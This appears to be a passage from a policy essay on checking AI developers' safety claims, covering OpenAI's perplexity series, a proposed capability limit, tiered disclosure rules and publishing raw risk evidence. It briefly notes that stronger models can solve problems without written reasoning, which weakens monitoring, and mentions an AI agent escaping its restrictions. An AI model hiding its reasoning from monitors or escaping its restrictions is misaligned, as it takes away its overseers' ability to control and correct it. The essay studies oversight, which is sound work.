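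The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Outsiders can use the results to compare OpenAI's models if they trust OpenAI's measurements. They can also check some earlier guesses. For example, GPT-4.5 predicts the code better than GPT-5, which came out six months later. This fits Epoch AI's argument that OpenAI spent less compute on training GPT-5, although a different mixture of training data could have had the same effect.

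Outsiders can't reproduce any of the fourteen values, because OpenAI publishes neither the code nor the pretrained models. They also can't measure another company's model on the same text, so the series does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

Microsoft is an exception. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data for MAI-2 Base, apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2. He said that Microsoft had OpenAI's permission and used the same tokeniser. The result is slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but nobody else has confirmed it. Microsoft is also a shareholder in OpenAI and, as Exame notes, has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so its test shows that a second company can use the data but doesn't establish that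 an independent one would be allowed to.

Comparing models from companies that use different tokenisers requires a correction. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, and the second looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives 0.20 for both. Taylor and McCoy propose another correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes comparisons across that change less certain but cannot explain the steep fall in 2026.

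The choice of text is a more serious problem. A developer that adds code to its training data will score better on code even if the model improves little at anything else. OpenAI similarly left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general abilities. Results on news, fiction and scientific papers would show whether the 2026 improvement was as large on other kinds of text. Moreover, if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the test, related models would probably predict it unusually well.

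Log-perplexity also does not capture most of what happens after pretraining, so anyone who followed only this measure from 2023 to 2025 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a value of 0.904, although o1 reasons far better. The value for o3 is only 0.011 below that of GPT-4, yet o3 could solve many mathematics problems that GPT-4 could not.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct predictions. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.3 on two, so it gets eight right. The second model still has the lower log-perplexity, 0.33 compared with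 0.55, because it is more confident when it is right.

Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach on this code. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model removed 18 per cent of the avoidable error if that value is 0.60, but almost half if it is 0.70. Equal steps on the chart may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

Pachocki wants to use the measure to limit development. He expects further transformative abilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading it a less dependable way to monitor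 them. At the average pace of the previous eleven months, the internal model's successors would reach 0.70 in about three months.

日本時事新聞 points out that Pachocki does not specify the limit's value, a penalty for crossing it or who would check the measurements. A binding limit would give developers a reason to manipulate the figure, for example by training with less code or moving some training to a later stage that the measurement does not cover. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Suleyman also does not consider different companies' scores directly comparable.

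An independent body could address part of this by collecting fresh text of several kinds, measuring every company's pretrained model on it, and publishing the text afterwards. Anyone could then repeat the measurement on open-weights models. The calculation would also be a good candidate for a zero-knowledge proof because it involves no random sampling and no grader.

### Weakening a claim to fit the evidence

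Some evidence will remain secret however much developers publish, and a reader has to decide what to make of claims that depend on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the permitted strength of a safety claim should depend on who can examine the evidence. Authors at the NeurIPS conference would assign each claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must show | What the claim can support |
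|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, and model version | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same materials to a panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
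| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim, and why nobody outside may see the evidence | Background only |

Under this rule, authors could still report a restricted result, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. In an invented example, the developer of a model called Frontier-7B makes three claims. The first is about weapons of mass destruction, and the developer shows a panel the 2,400 prompts behind it. The second is that the model's refusal rate on a public test rose from 71 to 94 per cent, and the evidence for this is open to everyone. The third is that 90 days of monitoring showed no sign of worsening incidents. Nobody can see those records, so this claim serves only as context.

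OpenAI's perplexity figures would count as restricted if the company used them to argue that a model was below an agreed limit. If a panel measured the models on the same code, OpenAI could make that argument with some qualifications. The rule thus rewards developers for each step towards openness without requiring full publication.

A developer might also game the tier system by choosing the restricted tier to avoid scrutiny and counting on journalists to ignore the label. Reviewers could reject the choice of tier, and the conference could ask for revisions, downgrade the claim or, in cases of bad faith, reject the paper. But none of these sanctions would apply to a press release or a system card, so a company could accept the weaker wording in its paper and still announce on its website that the model is safe.

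Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the prestige of peer review. DeepSeek's decision to submit R1 to *Nature* supports this, but the GPT-4 report shows that a company can get worldwide attention without a journal. The AlphaFold 3 case is a further warning that a journal may relax its rules to get a famous paper.

The strongest safety objection is that ordinary reviewers deciding whether publication is too risky may not recognise that a set of biology questions is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw the questions once they are public. Unnecessary secrecy is easier to correct later, so cautious reviewers will tend to approve secrecy, including for material that developers mainly want to keep from competitors.

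Controlled review has its own weaknesses. The panel would have five to seven members, either staff of national AI safety institutes or academics without ties to the developers. They would serve three-year terms and stay out of cases involving anyone they had worked with in the past five years. These rules make it harder for developers to capture the panel, but they also exclude many of the few people with enough expertise. The trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, fewer than the number of major models released in autumn 2026 alone.

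If a company runs an excellent test of whether its model could help build a biological weapon but can't show the test to anyone, the rule gives its claim no more weight than a competitor's unsupported assurance. This may also seem unfair to a careful developer, but outsiders can't tell the two claims apart, so universalism requires treating them alike. The company can change this by finding a reviewer it trusts with the material.

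### Publishing evidence about risk

The tiers assume that developers make definite claims. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that they make hardly any about the danger of losing control of AI. She says companies' statements are too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks verifying existing claims matters less for now than producing much more evidence. She recommends that outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, test them in several ways and publish as much of the raw evidence as possible.

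Under this arrangement, readers would still have to trust investigators to report truthfully what they saw, but they could read the evidence and draw their own conclusions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement. Incompetent or overly friendly evaluators would be easier to spot.

Cotra expects publication to have two further benefits. First, it is the main way to spread good safety practices between AI companies, because legal and social barriers make private exchange difficult. Researchers at these companies already read competitors' system cards to learn how they train and monitor models, but the cards rarely give enough detail to copy a method. Second, publication involves scientists who don't work for AI companies. They might recommend stricter standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster progress.

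METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not its code or the prompts it had given to its AI agents. Readers could judge how METR interpreted the passages it quoted, but they could not repeat the analysis that had selected those passages.

METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was harder to check. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR estimated the pace had doubled by October 2026, with a range from 30 per cent faster to three times as fast. Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. It also barred METR from publishing Anthropic's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, as distinct from better training methods.

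Both restrictions concern information that could change how worrying the result is. A doubling would be much less alarming if most of the extra progress went into safety research than if it went into more powerful models. Readers cannot judge this from the report, and METR could not judge the division of computing either. Kahn reports that AI safety experts criticised Anthropic for the restrictions. Readers do at least know about the restrictions, which is some support for Cotra's approach, since a verdict alone would have hidden that information was missing.

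Developers can object that publishing a safety method may also help competitors build better products. A detailed account of how a company trains a model to follow instructions, for instance, is useful for both safety and product development. A company that invests heavily in safety research would be paying for its competitors' progress. Because this objection is about money, it is weaker against publishing a description of failures than against publishing the method that fixed them, and a developer could publish the description alone.

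Misuse is harder to deal with, because full records of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help someone provoke the same behaviour elsewhere. Investigators could wait to publish a weakness until the developer has fixed it, as software researchers do, but if that takes several months, the company may have released a better model by then.

Publishing more evidence would not stop a developer from leaving out unfavorable results. It could release a thousand pages of transcripts and omit the ten worst. Readers would need to know how the developer chose the transcripts and how many it chose from. Preferably, an outsider would draw the sample at random.
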